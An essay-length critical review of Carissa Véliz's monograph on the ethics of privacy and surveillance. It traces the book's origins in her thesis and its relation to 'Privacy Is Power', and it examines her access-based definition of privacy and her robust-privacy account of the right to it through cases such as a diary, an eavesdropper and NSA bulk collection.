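# Carissa Véliz's "The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance"

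## The book, its relation to "Privacy Is Power", and its reviews

*The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance* is a book by the philosopher Carissa Véliz about what privacy is, what the right to it protects and what is wrong with surveillance. Véliz is an associate professor at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and a fellow of Hertford College. Oxford University Press published the hardback, which has about 250 pages, on 19 January 2024 in its Oxford Philosophical Monographs series. The book grew out of the doctoral thesis Véliz finished at Oxford in 2017. She published *Privacy Is Power*, a book for general readers about the trade in personal data, in 2020.

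Véliz begins *New book*, a shortened version of the introduction, by observing that philosophers have written far less about privacy than about justice, autonomy or equality, although privacy helps to protect all three. She guesses that for most of the past two centuries privacy norms worked well enough that nobody needed to think about them. As evidence she points to 1975, when three of the most influential articles on privacy, by Judith Jarvis Thomson, Thomas Scanlon and James Rachels, appeared in a single issue of *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. Watergate was recent, and a US Senate committee was investigating abuses by the intelligence agencies. A single journal issue, in which Scanlon was replying to Thomson, is weak evidence for a claim about two centuries. But Véliz's own case fits the pattern, since the Snowden disclosures of 2013 helped bring her to the subject.

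The book has five parts, each on a different question. The first is about where privacy comes from. Véliz argues that the desire for it has animal roots, and discusses four traits humans share with some other animals: the need to withdraw from others, the ability to deceive, the wish to save face, and discomfort at being stared at. In a chapter on history and anthropology, she then finds that almost all societies have practices that protect privacy.

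The second and longest part is about what privacy is. Véliz argues that the ordinary distinction between public and private cannot settle what ought to stay private. She criticises ten existing accounts of privacy, proposes her own and asks what another person has to know or perceive before you lose privacy to them. The third part, on why privacy matters, also includes a chapter on the value of surveillance, after which Véliz weighs the two against each other. In this part she also names the "surveillance delusion", the mistaken belief that surveillance has no significant moral costs.

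In the fourth part, Véliz asks what we should do about privacy, and answers with a theory of the right to privacy and a theory of duties. She takes the right to privacy to be a right to robust privacy, which is privacy that you have now and would keep in a range of relevant alternative circumstances. The duties include a civic duty to be reticent about yourself for the sake of the common good. The last question, "Where are we now?", gets one chapter, in which Véliz proposes a "Law of Digitization", according to which digitization implies surveillance because turning things into data makes them trackable.

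### Three questions and two accounts

Three questions recur in the philosophical literature and are best kept separate: what privacy is, what the right to privacy is, and why privacy is valuable. Suppose you are in a café, telling a friend that you plan to leave your job, and a stranger at the next table is listening. Whether you have lost privacy depends on what privacy is, while whether the stranger has wronged you depends on what the right to privacy is. You could answer both questions and still wonder why the eavesdropping matters if the stranger soon forgets what you said.

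On the access account, you have privacy to the extent that others do not in fact access certain things about you. Your friend and the stranger both know your plan now, so you have lost privacy to both, willingly to your friend and unwillingly to the stranger. On the control account, you have privacy to the extent that you control who accesses those things. You have lost privacy only to the stranger, because you chose to tell your friend but had no say in whether the stranger found out.

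If the stranger is wearing headphones, they could have listened but didn't. On the access account, your privacy toward the stranger is intact. A control theorist has some reason to disagree, since it was up to the stranger, not you, whether your plan reached the next table. Both accounts therefore have awkward implications. The control account may imply a loss of privacy where nobody learned anything, and the access account implies that you lose privacy when you confide in a friend.

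Véliz accepts that second consequence. In *Más sobre privacidad* (2021), a reply to two Spanish commentators on the popular book, she observes that enjoying intimacy with someone means giving up part of your privacy to them. In the monograph, she sets out her own hybrid account, which uses access to explain privacy and its loss, and control to explain the right to privacy and its violation.

### From thesis to monograph

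Véliz had begun a dissertation on a different topic in ethics. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *Carissa Véliz*, she recalls that she was also researching her family, refugees from the Spanish Civil War who had gone to Mexico, and that the archives held a good deal they had never told their descendants. She wondered whether she had a right to know these things, or to write about them. That same summer Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that intelligence agencies were carrying out mass surveillance. She looked for philosophical work on privacy, found little, most of it dated, and changed her topic. She told much the same story at the popular book's 2020 launch, which the University of Oxford recorded. The monograph tries to use one theory to cover both what a granddaughter may find out about her grandparents and what a state may collect about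 everybody.

The thesis, Véliz (2017), *On Privacy*, has seven chapters. Most of their subjects have a place in the book:

| Thesis chapter | Place in the book |
|---|---|
| 1. Origins of privacy | Chapters 1 and 2 |
| 2. Privacy and the public/private divide | Chapter 3 |
| 3. Earlier definitions of privacy | Chapter 4 |
| 4. Véliz's definition; the right to privacy; perceptions of privacy; obligations | Chapters 5, 10, 11 and 12 |
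| 5. Security and privacy | No chapter of its own; security is an example in chapter 9 |
| 6. Privacy and transparency | No chapter of its own; accountability, a related value, is an example in chapter 9 |
| 7. Algorithms and privacy | No chapter of its own |

The core of the theory was in place by 2017. *On Privacy* already defines privacy as remaining "personally unaccessed" and treats the right to privacy as a right to a robustly demanding good, one that you fully have only if you would still have it in different circumstances. One crowded chapter of the thesis became four in the book. The book's chapters on the epistemology of privacy, the value of privacy, the value of surveillance and the present state of privacy have no counterpart among the thesis chapters.

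The book keeps less of the thesis's applied half. There Véliz argued that mass surveillance is a disproportionate, unnecessary and ineffective response to terrorism, that people should use encryption widely, and that privacy sometimes justifies limits on transparency. She also argued that we cannot lose privacy to computer algorithms and that decision-making algorithms cannot violate our right to it, because algorithms are currently neither our peers nor morally responsible agents. The book's chapter list gives no reason to assume that it defends all these conclusions again. In their place, the book discusses more generally how to weigh privacy against surveillance, with security, accountability and democracy as examples.

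### "Privacy Is Power"

Véliz meant to write an academic book first. She told Hendrix that the more she researched the subject, the more urgent it seemed, and she decided to write the book she would have liked to read when she first got worried. *Privacy Is Power* (Véliz, 2020) came out on 24 September 2020 and is meant to warn policymakers and ordinary citizens.

The popular book, "Privacy Is Power", opens with a day in someone's life and the data that companies and governments collect during it. It then traces the history of this collection to three causes. First, Google, which had an excellent search engine but no way to pay for it, discovered that personal data made advertising very profitable. Then the attacks of 11 September 2001 pushed aside the US Federal Trade Commission's proposals for regulating data and gave governments a motive to copy the data companies were gathering. Later,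 technology companies spread the story that privacy was obsolete.

The book's main claim is that personal data gives its holder power, above all to predict and influence what people do. Véliz borrows Bertrand Russell's idea that power, like energy, changes from one form into another, so a firm with a lot of data can turn it into money and then into political influence. She adds that privacy is collective because your genetic data, for instance, exposes relatives you will never meet.

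In *We need to stop the data economy*, an article from the same autumn, Véliz (2020) calls for a complete ban on trade in personal data, which she argues should not be for sale, just as votes and organs are not. She also wants anyone who holds your data to have a fiduciary duty, as doctors and lawyers do, to use it only in your interest. At the launch recorded by the University of Oxford, she added a ban on personalised content, regular deletion of data and much better cybersecurity. Individuals can help by choosing services that collect less data, and by asking companies to show them their data or delete it. Even ignored requests leave a record that regulators can use.

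None of this requires a definition of privacy, but academic readers noticed that the book lacks one. Turégano Mansilla (2021), in *Privacidad en un mundo digital*, remarks that no chapter explains what Véliz means by privacy or what makes it valuable, and that the assumptions are more or less implicit. In some passages privacy is a space free from outside pressure, and in others it is a capacity to decide and control. Fernández Barbudo (2021), in *Lo indecible de la privacidad contemporánea*, also finds no explicit definition, but he does find a coherent conception in which the various threats to privacy all limit personal autonomy. Evers (2021), in *Book Review*, admired the book as an ethics page-turner but wanted more theory, especially on how privacy relates to autonomy.

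The monograph fills the largest of these gaps, with four chapters on what privacy is and a separate one on its value. Véliz had already worked out a definition and an account of the right to privacy in the thesis, so their absence from "Privacy Is Power" in 2020 looks like a choice about audience. In the reply to the Spanish commentators, Véliz describes privacy as something like a personal bubble away from others, and a sentence or two later as the right to keep certain kinds of information from third parties. The monograph carefully distinguishes privacy from the right to privacy. It shares the reply's point that nobody simply has or lacks privacy, because privacy is always privacy with respect to someone.

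Critics have less reason to be satisfied on other points. Evers asked for a deeper analysis of how the loss of privacy affects poor and marginalised people, and pointed out that the popular book never explicitly mentions domination. In the monograph, Véliz calls imposing surveillance on someone an act of domination, but she doesn't devote a chapter to unequal exposure. Fernández Barbudo objected more fundamentally that her framework remains individualist and that only a "post-individual" one could make sense of collective privacy. Véliz rejected this in her reply, asking what a political community is if not a set of individuals. Her account of the civic duty of reticence in the monograph is consistent with that reply, since it assigns each person a duty to protect a common good. I doubt this would persuade Fernández Barbudo.

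### Reviews of the monograph

Lauritz Munch and Jakob Mainz reviewed the monograph for the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*. Mainz (2021), *I Know What You'll Do Next Summer*, is a doctoral dissertation at Aalborg University on informational privacy and the ethics of data analytics, and in 2023 the two published a joint paper on what privacy is. In the extract that accompanies the publisher's description of *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, they say that Véliz has done "a terrific job", recommend the book as the best way into the literature and expect her account to be a centre of attention for years. Their praise counts for more than a newcomer's would because they have a position of their own in the debate. Hernández (2025), a master's thesis in logic at the University of Amsterdam, defends and extends Véliz's hybrid account, which is some early sign that their prediction was right.

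In *Véliz's The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, a review for *Surveillance & Society*, Kumar (2024) places the book beside Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and judges it a significant addition to scholarship on privacy. Kumar, of Guru Gobind Singh Indraprastha University in India, thinks it suitable for policymakers and lawyers as well as philosophers.

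In *Book Review*, written for the Center for Digital Trust at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, Garcia Morales is less sure how broad the book's audience is. He is interested in both philosophy and technology, and finds the early chapters dense enough that some people may skip them, while the later ones read more like ordinary non-fiction. He still calls the book the most complete reference on the ethics of privacy and the data economy that he has read.

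The publisher also quotes D. Bantz in *CHOICE*, who praises the book's clear reasoning and thinks it is likely to become a touchstone for later defences of privacy as a basic right. Publishers choose extracts to sell books, so this one is weaker evidence than a full review, though it does include Bantz's remark that readers "may argue with some of the author's conclusions".

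## What privacy is and when it is lost

Under Véliz's definition, you have privacy with respect to another person to the extent that they have not accessed your personal information or personal space. The definition does not depend on whether the access is wrong, so you lose privacy when a doctor examines you, just as you do when a voyeur watches you.

### Personal information and personal space

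Véliz's clearest explanation of why privacy covers personal space as well as information is in an earlier book chapter, *In the Privacy of Our Streets* (2018). She imagines Tom peeping through Dana's bedroom window. Dana is only reading the newspaper and doesn't mind Tom knowing that, but she may still be upset. If she notices him and can't make him go away, she may be unable to concentrate. Véliz concludes that people care about who can see, hear, touch and smell them, as well as about what others find out.

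A defender of purely informational privacy could answer that Tom does learn what Dana is doing in her bedroom at that moment. But if Dana had told him over the phone that she was in her room with the newspaper, he would have had the same information, and she would hardly have felt watched.

Personal space is the zone around a person in which social norms lead them to expect that nobody will see, hear, smell or touch them. In 2018 Véliz called it the "autotopos" and described it as a bubble that grows or shrinks with the conventions of a place. Someone can enter it by perceiving you in a zone where your culture lets you expect to be alone, such as a toilet, or by witnessing you in a situation for which people typically want few witnesses or none, such as being naked. Perception through cameras and microphones counts too. Because the bubble isn't a piece of territory, a camera outside your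 bedroom window enters it without crossing your threshold, while a stranger who walks on land you own on another continent, and have never visited, trespasses without affecting your privacy.

In *The Epistemology of Privacy*, Hernández (2025) describes a harder case from a talk by Elizabeth Ventham. A teenager's sibling enters the teenager's room but can't see, hear, smell or touch anything there. Hernández thinks the sibling's presence alone may still feel like an invasion. Véliz mentions presence among the things people expect to be free from in such places, but she explains access through the senses, so on her account the teenager has lost no privacy.

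A single act often gives access to both a person's information and their space. Véliz (2019), in *The Internet and Privacy*, discusses an American musician whose former boyfriend uploaded seven videos of them having sex to dozens of pornographic sites. Viewers saw her naked and learned that she had slept with a man, which was especially sensitive because she described herself online as a lesbian. Someone who only heard about the videos would have learned the same information without seeing her.

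Véliz argued in 2018 that the informational and sensory halves of the definition both count as privacy because both consist in being "personally unaccessed", and because people have related interests in remaining so. They want to avoid harm from those who know about their lives, to rest from the demands of company, to escape judgement and ridicule, and to be spared the discomfort of being watched. The first interest depends mostly on information and the last mostly on the senses, so the interests alone would not unify the two halves, and most of the unity has to come from the notion of access.

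In 2018, Véliz defined personal information as the kind of information that people in a given society commonly don't want anyone to know except themselves and perhaps a few others they choose. She also included anything that a particular person is especially sensitive about and has taken measures to conceal. Her example in 2019 was someone shy about her achievements who keeps them secret to avoid becoming the centre of attention.

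This wording makes what counts as personal information depend on prevailing attitudes, which can change for bad reasons. In 2010 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that privacy was no longer a social norm. Véliz thinks he was wrong. But if he had been right, and most people had stopped minding who read their messages, those messages would have contained much less personal information under the 2018 wording, and Facebook could have read them with little loss of privacy for anyone.

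A test based on what people have reason not to share widely gives a better result. Under this test, facts that an insurer could use against you stay personal even if you and everyone you know have stopped worrying about insurers. The test also protects someone who has good reason to keep a fact secret but hasn't yet tried to conceal it. However, it is somewhat less neutral, because nobody can tell whether privacy has been lost without first judging what reasons people have. Hernández accepts a similar lack of neutrality by treating information as personal when it can put someone in a vulnerable position. On that view, sexual orientation would stop being personal information in a society without discrimination.

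Hernández also argues that any fact about you can become personal in the right circumstances. Suppose a sedentary man of 30 tells a friend that he ate 3,500 calories yesterday. The friend has studied nutrition, knows that the recommended figure for him is about 2,500, and infers that he is likely to develop heart disease. The example is good, but Véliz doesn't have to treat calorie counts as personal because of it. She can say that the man loses privacy when his friend infers something true about his health.

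### Public places

Véliz challenges the simple view that whatever happens in private places is private and whatever happens in public places is not. The photographer Nick Turpin takes roughly this view of the street. Her example is a man hit by a car. Paramedics cut through his clothes to treat him, and it is far from clear that witnesses may photograph him naked and injured just because he is lying in the road. Véliz uses the case again in the monograph. In Hernández's retelling, a bystander films the injured person's bare torso and publishes the recording.

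The home is often a poor place to find privacy, because relatives ask questions and neighbours snoop. People go out to get away from them, and a crowd that takes no notice can be as good as solitude. Who funds or owns a place doesn't determine whether it is private either. Patients are entitled to privacy in public hospitals as much as in private ones, and Zuccotti Park in New York, where the Occupy Wall Street protesters camped, is a public square with a private owner. If the private sphere is instead defined as whatever is no legitimate concern of other people, then calling something private only repeats the conclusion that others should keep out of it, and gives no reason for it.

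William Parent's 1983 definition has a related fault. Parent defines privacy as the condition in which others do not know undocumented personal information about you, so anything in newspapers or public records falls outside it. Hernández objects with an example from Adam Moore. A person walking in the park sheds hairs that contain genetic information, but leaving them on a public path doesn't make that information everyone's business.

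### The rival definitions

The oldest view Véliz criticizes is that privacy is the "right to be let alone", which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended in 1890 against reporters with instant cameras. Like Thomson and Parent before her, she holds that being let alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy. Tom could watch Dana every night without disturbing her, while a fundraiser who blocks your path doesn't let you alone but learns nothing about you.

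The control account implies losses of privacy where nobody has learned anything, and it also misses losses that people bring on themselves. Hernández imagines a social media user who posts their own credit card details to seem rich and reckless. The user chose to share the details but still lost privacy, because their followers now have the number.

Ruth Gavison's 1980 account, which defines privacy as a limitation of others' access to a person, is closer to Véliz's. But such a limit may be useless. Following Parent, Hernández describes an eavesdropper on a phone line so bad that only every second or third word comes through. The eavesdropper has limited access but can still work out the rest.

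A stricter version, which Hernández finds in the work of Jeffrey Reiman, requires that others be unable to gain access. Véliz chose the word "unaccessed", which she could find in no dictionary, to avoid this requirement. "Inaccessible" means that nobody can get in, and she means only that nobody has. If Tom finds Dana's diary and leaves it shut, the diary is accessible to him but unaccessed, and Véliz holds that Dana has lost no privacy. Dana would need control over the diary to make sure that Tom could not read it, so defining privacy as inaccessibility leads back to a control account, as Hernández points out.

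Thomson thought the right to privacy derived entirely from other rights, such as property rights. Véliz objects that this multiplies rights, because each privacy wrong would have to violate some other right, and many of these are rights nobody would ordinarily recognise.

In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows appropriately, according to the norms of the particular setting. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* that a privacy norm depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is and what rule governs its transmission. A doctor who passes your health records to a stranger breaks the rule of confidentiality and so violates the integrity of the context.

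Véliz considers Nissenbaum's theory too vague and too permissive towards social norms. The second criticism is only partly fair, because existing norms don't settle the final judgement. As Register and colleagues describe it, Nissenbaum's method first identifies a breach of existing norms, then asks how the breach affects the purposes of the setting, such as patients' wellbeing, and wider values, such as individual interests. But because the method starts from a breach, it might never assess a bad practice that has long been the norm. Véliz also relies on norms to set the limits of personal space and, in the 2018 version, to determine what counts as personal information.

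Daniel Solove gave up the search for a single definition and sorted the aspects of privacy into a taxonomy. He borrowed Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, that things we call by one name may overlap without all sharing any one feature. Véliz objects that this provides no useful way to tell what concerns privacy from what doesn't. A pluralist could reply that a typology can have more structure. *Unity in Privacy Diversity*, a law review article, describes the kinds of privacy found in different legal systems and relates them to one another in definite ways. For instance, protection of the home and freedom in personal decisions are the negative and positive sides of privacy in the intimate sphere. A typology with that much structure might also be able to exclude what doesn't concern privacy. It would still include decisions, which Véliz leaves out because she finds decisional privacy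 hard to tell apart from autonomy.

### What an observer has to believe

An access account of privacy needs a criterion for when someone has accessed a piece of information. Knowing the information is clearly enough, but Véliz argues that weak knowledge is also enough, meaning true belief, whether or not it is justified.

The belief must be true. *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?* (Schneider, 2025) tests this requirement with a letter in which John's mother falsely tells him that his father is a convicted murderer. A visitor reads the letter and believes it. On Véliz's view, John has lost no privacy about his father's conviction, because there was no conviction. She counts spreading such stories as libel or slander, though she allows that they can lead to losses of privacy later. For example, a woman facing false rumours about her sex life may feel compelled to reveal that she is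 single and celibate.

Schneider is dissatisfied because a visitor who reads the letter and tells nobody still seems to have wronged John, despite defaming no one. This may be partly because the visitor also learns something true, such as what John's mother has been telling him. David Matheson similarly argued that someone who reads a diary full of fantasies learns about the writer's imagination. Véliz can accept all this without giving up the truth requirement.

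Whether a belief must be justified to cause a loss of privacy is more contentious. Suppose your friend comes to believe, through wishful thinking, that you are pregnant, and you are. Most philosophers who have written on the epistemology of privacy, including Matheson and Don Fallis, see no loss of privacy here. Véliz does, and Hernández sets out her argument. Nobody, including you, has any reason to suspect that the belief is a fluke, and your friend begins to treat you differently and tells other people. Another friend, who believes the same thing because your partner told them, may behave in exactly the same way, with the same effects on you. Véliz argues that if you have lost privacy to the second friend, you have also lost it to the first. For the same reason, she doubts Martijn Blaauw's proposal that a loss is less severe when the belief behind it is weakly supported.

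Schneider notes the curious implication that someone who invents a vicious story to defame you invades your privacy if the story happens to be true.

Hernández replies that Véliz has confused losses of privacy with wrongs. A friend who spreads the news wrongs you, whatever their belief is based on, but that doesn't show that the lucky guess was a loss of privacy. Hernández also objects to the argument from consequences, using a case in which a machine learning model wrongly predicts that someone has committed childcare benefit fraud. Their friends stop trusting them and their employer fires them, just as would have happened if they were guilty. If equal consequences meant equal losses, this person would have lost privacy about a fraud that never happened, and Véliz herself denies that privacy can be lost over falsehoods. Privacy can also be lost without such consequences, as when a flatmate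 accidentally sees you naked and does their best to forget it.

This is a convincing objection to the argument from consequences. Véliz could reply that consequences matter only once the belief is true, but she would then need another reason to count a guess as a kind of access. In ordinary speech it isn't one, since someone can guess what is in a locked drawer without opening it.

Hernández's alternative also has a difficulty. It requires a true belief with some "epistemic merit", such as a justification, a reliable source or a causal link to the fact. Yet Hernández also calls privacy, as opposed to the right to privacy, "path-independent", meaning that it depends only on whether someone has accessed the information, not on how. A condition on where a belief came from looks like a condition on the path. The best reply is probably that epistemic merit determines whether access took place,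 while the morality of the route bears on the right to privacy. This reply is defensible, but it concedes that a belief's origin matters to privacy itself. Véliz's view is simpler because it considers only what is now in the other person's mind.

### Kramer, Elaine and the other "hybrid"

A case in the monograph poses a problem for the other half of the definition. Kramer sees Elaine naked, but he thinks he is hallucinating, or is too drunk to believe what he sees. Véliz tends to think that Elaine has not lost privacy to him, because belief is important for privacy.

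In their review of the book, Munch and Mainz find this verdict puzzling. If access to personal space is enough for a loss of privacy, Kramer's beliefs should make no difference, because he has seen Elaine in the sort of situation that people typically don't want others to witness. They also think Elaine could reasonably complain that her privacy was invaded, which is hard to explain if her privacy is intact.

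In *To Believe, or Not to Believe* (2023), Munch and Mainz had defended the opposite verdict in a very similar case. Someone X-rays another person's safe and sees a nude photograph inside, but is drunk, has often hallucinated when drunk, and dismisses the sight as another hallucination. The observer forms no belief about the photograph and, given the past hallucinations, would not have been justified in forming one. Munch and Mainz still find it intuitive that the safe's owner has lost privacy, and they attribute the loss to the observer's perception alone.

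From this, Munch and Mainz derive what they call the Hybrid View. On this view, you have privacy from someone about a personal fact if and only if that person has no epistemically warranted belief in it and is not perceiving it. They keep the condition about belief because people can infer intimate facts they have never perceived. Véliz's account is also a hybrid, but it combines access and control, while theirs combines two forms of access and sets aside the dispute about control.

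Munch and Mainz have a second argument for perception. Suppose the observer X-rays the safe, learns everything in it, and later X-rays it again. The second look also seems to be a violation, although it may produce no new belief. Steven Davis had suggested that each look does produce a new belief, about what the safe contains at that moment. Munch and Mainz reply with the case of a thief who has stolen a sexual photograph and already studied it closely. The thief's beliefs about where things are change both when the thief lays the photograph face down and when the thief turns it face up again, but looking at it face up is much worse. Hernández, discussing a similar case from Fallis, explains the later looks as access to personal space. Véliz can say the same if she lets perception count even when it produces no new belief.

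That is a good reason for Véliz to change her mind about Kramer. She could say that Elaine has lost privacy over her personal space, and that whether Elaine has also lost privacy over information depends on what Kramer believes. The definition already allows for this, and Véliz stated her verdict only as a tendency. If she kept the verdict and required belief for every loss, she could not explain why a second look matters, and Dana's discomfort at the window would again have to be explained by what Tom learned.

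The Hybrid View also has an odd consequence. Munch and Mainz treat perception as a state that lasts only while the thing perceived is there to sustain it. Once Kramer looks away, he is no longer perceiving Elaine and still has no warranted belief about what he saw, so she regains full privacy with respect to him, even if he remembers the scene vividly. If someone tells him the next morning that he wasn't hallucinating, she loses that privacy again.

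The two sides also disagree about the pregnancy case. Munch and Mainz hold that a belief must be warranted to count as a loss of privacy, and wrote in 2023 that few, if any, philosophers would count an unwarranted one, such as a belief left over from a vivid dream. A year later Véliz took almost exactly the position they thought few would hold. For her, belief decides whether privacy is lost, so she finds a loss in the pregnancy case, although the friend has perceived nothing, and none in Kramer's case, although he has perceived everything.

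This helps to explain another complaint in the review, that Véliz seems to assume that information is the only object of privacy. Taken literally, the complaint doesn't fit her definition, which names both personal space and personal information, or her argument, which began with Dana and her newspaper. Munch and Mainz may see less of a difference between the two than Véliz does, since they limit their own view to informational privacy and regard perception as a way of gaining information about one's surroundings. Still, Véliz's verdict on Kramer gives them some excuse, because she treats the sight of a naked body as if only the resulting belief could matter.

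The complaint is stronger if it concerns decisions. Some philosophers hold that privacy protects personal choices from interference. Véliz finds this hard to separate from autonomy, but that is not necessarily a problem for their view, since privacy and autonomy could overlap. Hernández, who otherwise follows Véliz closely, treats decisional privacy as protecting part of what autonomy protects, but places it under the right to privacy rather than in the definition of privacy.

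## What the right to privacy protects

If Tom finds Dana's diary and leaves it shut, Dana has lost no privacy to him, whatever his reasons. But she has grounds for complaint if he means to read it later, and none if he would never read it. Véliz therefore treats the right to privacy as a right to robust privacy, which extends to "relevant possible worlds", meaning other ways that things might have gone or might yet go.

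### Robust privacy

The model for this is Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. Suppose a slave has a kindly master who never interferes. On the republican view, the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and nobody would stop it. As Hernández explains, Véliz reasons the same way about privacy, so the fact that nobody has looked yet doesn't mean your right to privacy has been respected.

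This is how the hybrid account includes control. If Tom would leave the diary shut however curious he became, whether he reads it depends on Dana's permission and not on his mood. Véliz also follows Joseph Raz in holding that rights protect people's interests by placing duties on others, so her account must cover how Tom should act as well as what Dana may demand.

### Four things that can happen to a diary

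Véliz's main example in the book is a diary that someone leaves at another person's house. It is related to a case from Macnish's *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018). We can call the diary's owner Dana and the other person Tom.

In the mildest version, Tom would quite like to read Dana's diary but can't be bothered to get off the sofa. Dana keeps her privacy, but Tom fails to respect her right to it. To respect it, he would have to be, in Véliz's words, "disposed to refrain" from reading without her consent, even if he came to despise her, grew very curious, or could make money from something she had written. Under the formal definition, which is Hernández's reconstruction, someone who hasn't invaded your privacy still fails to respect your right if they were merely lucky or lazy, or if they would be ready to invade it in relevant possible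 worlds. Tom would therefore also fail to respect Dana's right if he never noticed the diary but would have read it if he had.

Now suppose Tom puts the diary in his desk to read at the weekend. He violates Dana's right to privacy, although she still hasn't lost any privacy. Munch's *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* quotes Véliz as saying that a person violates your right if he "secures a position from which he can invade" your privacy and intends to invade it now, in the future or in some counterfactual circumstance. In Hernández's reconstruction, a person also violates the right by trying to invade someone's privacy or by succeeding. Tom tries but fails if he opens the diary and finds it in a shorthand he can't read. He succeeds if he reads it, and only then does Dana lose privacy.

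In the last version, the police learn that the diary contains information that could save a thousand lives, and they read it. Dana loses as much privacy as she would have lost to Tom, but the police have infringed her right rather than violated it. Véliz counts an act as a violation only "absent outweighing conflicting considerations", and saving a thousand lives outweighs keeping a diary private. Hernández mentions a harder case, in which Kafka's friend published work that Kafka had wanted to keep unpublished. Whether the friend violated Kafka's right or only infringed it depends on how much later readers' interest in the work should count.

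A right that extends to other possible circumstances needs a limit, because in some of them almost anyone would read almost anything. According to Hernández, Véliz counts only those in which the moral reasons to respect the right still outweigh the competing considerations. So it doesn't count against Tom if he would hand the diary to the police to save a thousand lives.

This limit excludes good reasons for reading the diary but not unlikely temptations. Hernández wonders how it could exclude a case in which Tom wants revenge for something terrible Dana has done to him. It doesn't seem to, because revenge wouldn't justify reading her diary. But then hardly anyone fully respects anyone else's right, since most people would look if provoked enough or offered enough money. Véliz could avoid this conclusion by also considering how easily the tempting circumstances could arise, much as we call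 a bridge safe even though some imaginable lorry would bring it down.

Véliz is more careful about the danger that the right might shrink as people get used to losing their privacy. In the monograph she replaces her 2018 wording about personal information with a test of what people "have reason not to want to share widely". According to Hernández, Véliz ties these reasons to goods that privacy protects, such as autonomy, safety and democracy.

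The slave analogy does not quite match the definitions. Suppose Tom keeps Dana's diary on his shelf and would not open it in any relevant circumstance. He resembles a perfectly reliable kindly master. Pettit's slave is unfree even under such a master, because the master has the power to interfere, but Tom neither violates Dana's right nor fails to respect it. That is surely the right result for Tom, since otherwise you would wrong everyone who left a bag at your house, just because you could open it. It is less satisfying for a company holding millions of records. Hernández takes Véliz's theory to imply that a company that could easily look is not respecting your right, but the definitions are about intentions and dispositions, not power.

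### Data that nobody read

The gap matters for Snowden's 2013 disclosures, which brought Véliz to the subject. The documents showed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting internet and mobile phone data indiscriminately. The agencies answered that no person ever looked at most of it.

Macnish saw that this answer depends on what privacy is. If the control account is correct, the agencies invaded people's privacy on a huge scale, because people lost control of their data when the agencies took it; if the access account is correct, they did not. Macnish argues that the control account is mistaken and, as Munch reports, concludes that the agencies mostly did not violate privacy rights, though they may have done wrong in some other way. According to Hernández, the alternative is that the wrong lies in the risks to people's privacy and in how the collection makes them feel.

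Véliz agrees with Macnish that people whose data sat unread had lost no privacy, but she thinks collecting the data violated their right to it. The agencies had secured a position from which they could invade people's privacy, just as Tom did when he put the diary in his desk. She also rejects the explanation based on risk, because she thinks the agencies would have abused people's privacy even if they could have made the stored data perfectly safe. Hernández adds the case of an analyst who looks up somebody's name out of curiosity and violates that person's right by trying, even though the agency turns out to have nothing on them.

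Véliz's verdict matches what most people felt in 2013, but the comparison with the desk drawer is imperfect. Tom intends to read Dana's diary, while the NSA had no plan to read your messages in particular and would have read them only if you became interesting to it. Véliz's wording covers this case, since it includes an intention to invade in "some counterfactual circumstance". But a defender of the agencies could say that they intended to read messages only when they had a good enough reason, such as evidence of a planned attack. If the reason really is good enough, that circumstance doesn't count under Véliz's own limit.

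Véliz could answer that nobody should trust the agencies to be so scrupulous. This is plausible, but it makes the violation depend on how they behave. Or she could return to the example of the slave and say that such power is objectionable whatever its holder intends. This reply is stronger and closer to the spirit of her theory, but she would have to drop the requirement of intention, at least for institutions. In either case, the collection would be an infringement and not a violation if its security benefits outweighed people's privacy, but Véliz denied in the thesis that they did.

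Software does much of the processing of such data, and *On privacy* claims that algorithms can neither take our privacy nor violate our right to it, because they are neither our peers nor moral agents. Véliz's summary of the monograph does not repeat this claim.

The claim doesn't excuse the people who run the software. A filter that scans your email doesn't itself wrong you, but the agency that installed it may have put itself in a position to read your email. It is harder to find a violation if nobody means to look. Hernández asks about an algorithm that uses your personal information, which no person has accessed, to choose advertisements that influence what you buy. If the company has made sure that no employee will ever see the data, nobody there intends to take your privacy, and according to the thesis the algorithm doesn't take any either. Hernández still thinks that automated advertising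 can violate the right to privacy. To agree, Véliz would need to add a condition about how people use information to her conditions about access. Otherwise the complaint against the company has to be that it manipulates you, not that it violates your right to privacy.

### Munch's objections

Munch agrees with Véliz that an agency can violate your right to privacy without reducing your privacy. The "alignment challenge", as he calls it, is to explain how this is possible. In one of his two examples, Barrack hides a camera in Dough's house but never watches the footage. In the other, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. Both seem to have violated someone's right to privacy, although neither has learned anything true.

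Munch grants that Véliz's theory gives the right verdicts in these cases. Barrack could watch the footage whenever he liked, and Shoshana could review her excellent evidence and draw better conclusions. Véliz has an even simpler answer about Shoshana if trying to invade someone's privacy is enough for a violation.

One of his objections is that the theory is "strikingly revisionary", because Véliz defines privacy as being unaccessed but makes the right to privacy a right to something else. Hernández replies that both ways of making the definition and the right match are worse. If the right protected only against actual access, a colleague who kept asking about your sex life would not violate it as long as you never answered. If privacy itself were robust, we would lose the plain notion of privacy that describes what others have and haven't found out.

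The objection also overstates the gap. You can't have robust privacy without privacy, so the right still protects privacy as Véliz defines it, only more securely. Other defenders of the access account extend the right similarly. Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, imagines a prison cell with a hatch that somebody else controls. Even if nobody ever opens it, the prisoner seems to have a complaint about privacy. Lundgren shows that an access theorist can explain this by adding a right not to have others put your privacy at substantial risk.

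An account based on risk covers some cases that Véliz's conditions miss. Lundgren describes a hacker who strips the security from your private files so that anyone could open them, though nobody does. A hacker who does this for fun, with no interest in reading the files, has not secured a position with the intention of invading your privacy, but has put it at risk. But Munch points out that Shoshana may reason so badly that there is almost no risk of her learning anything about Linda, and she still shouldn't have opened the diary.

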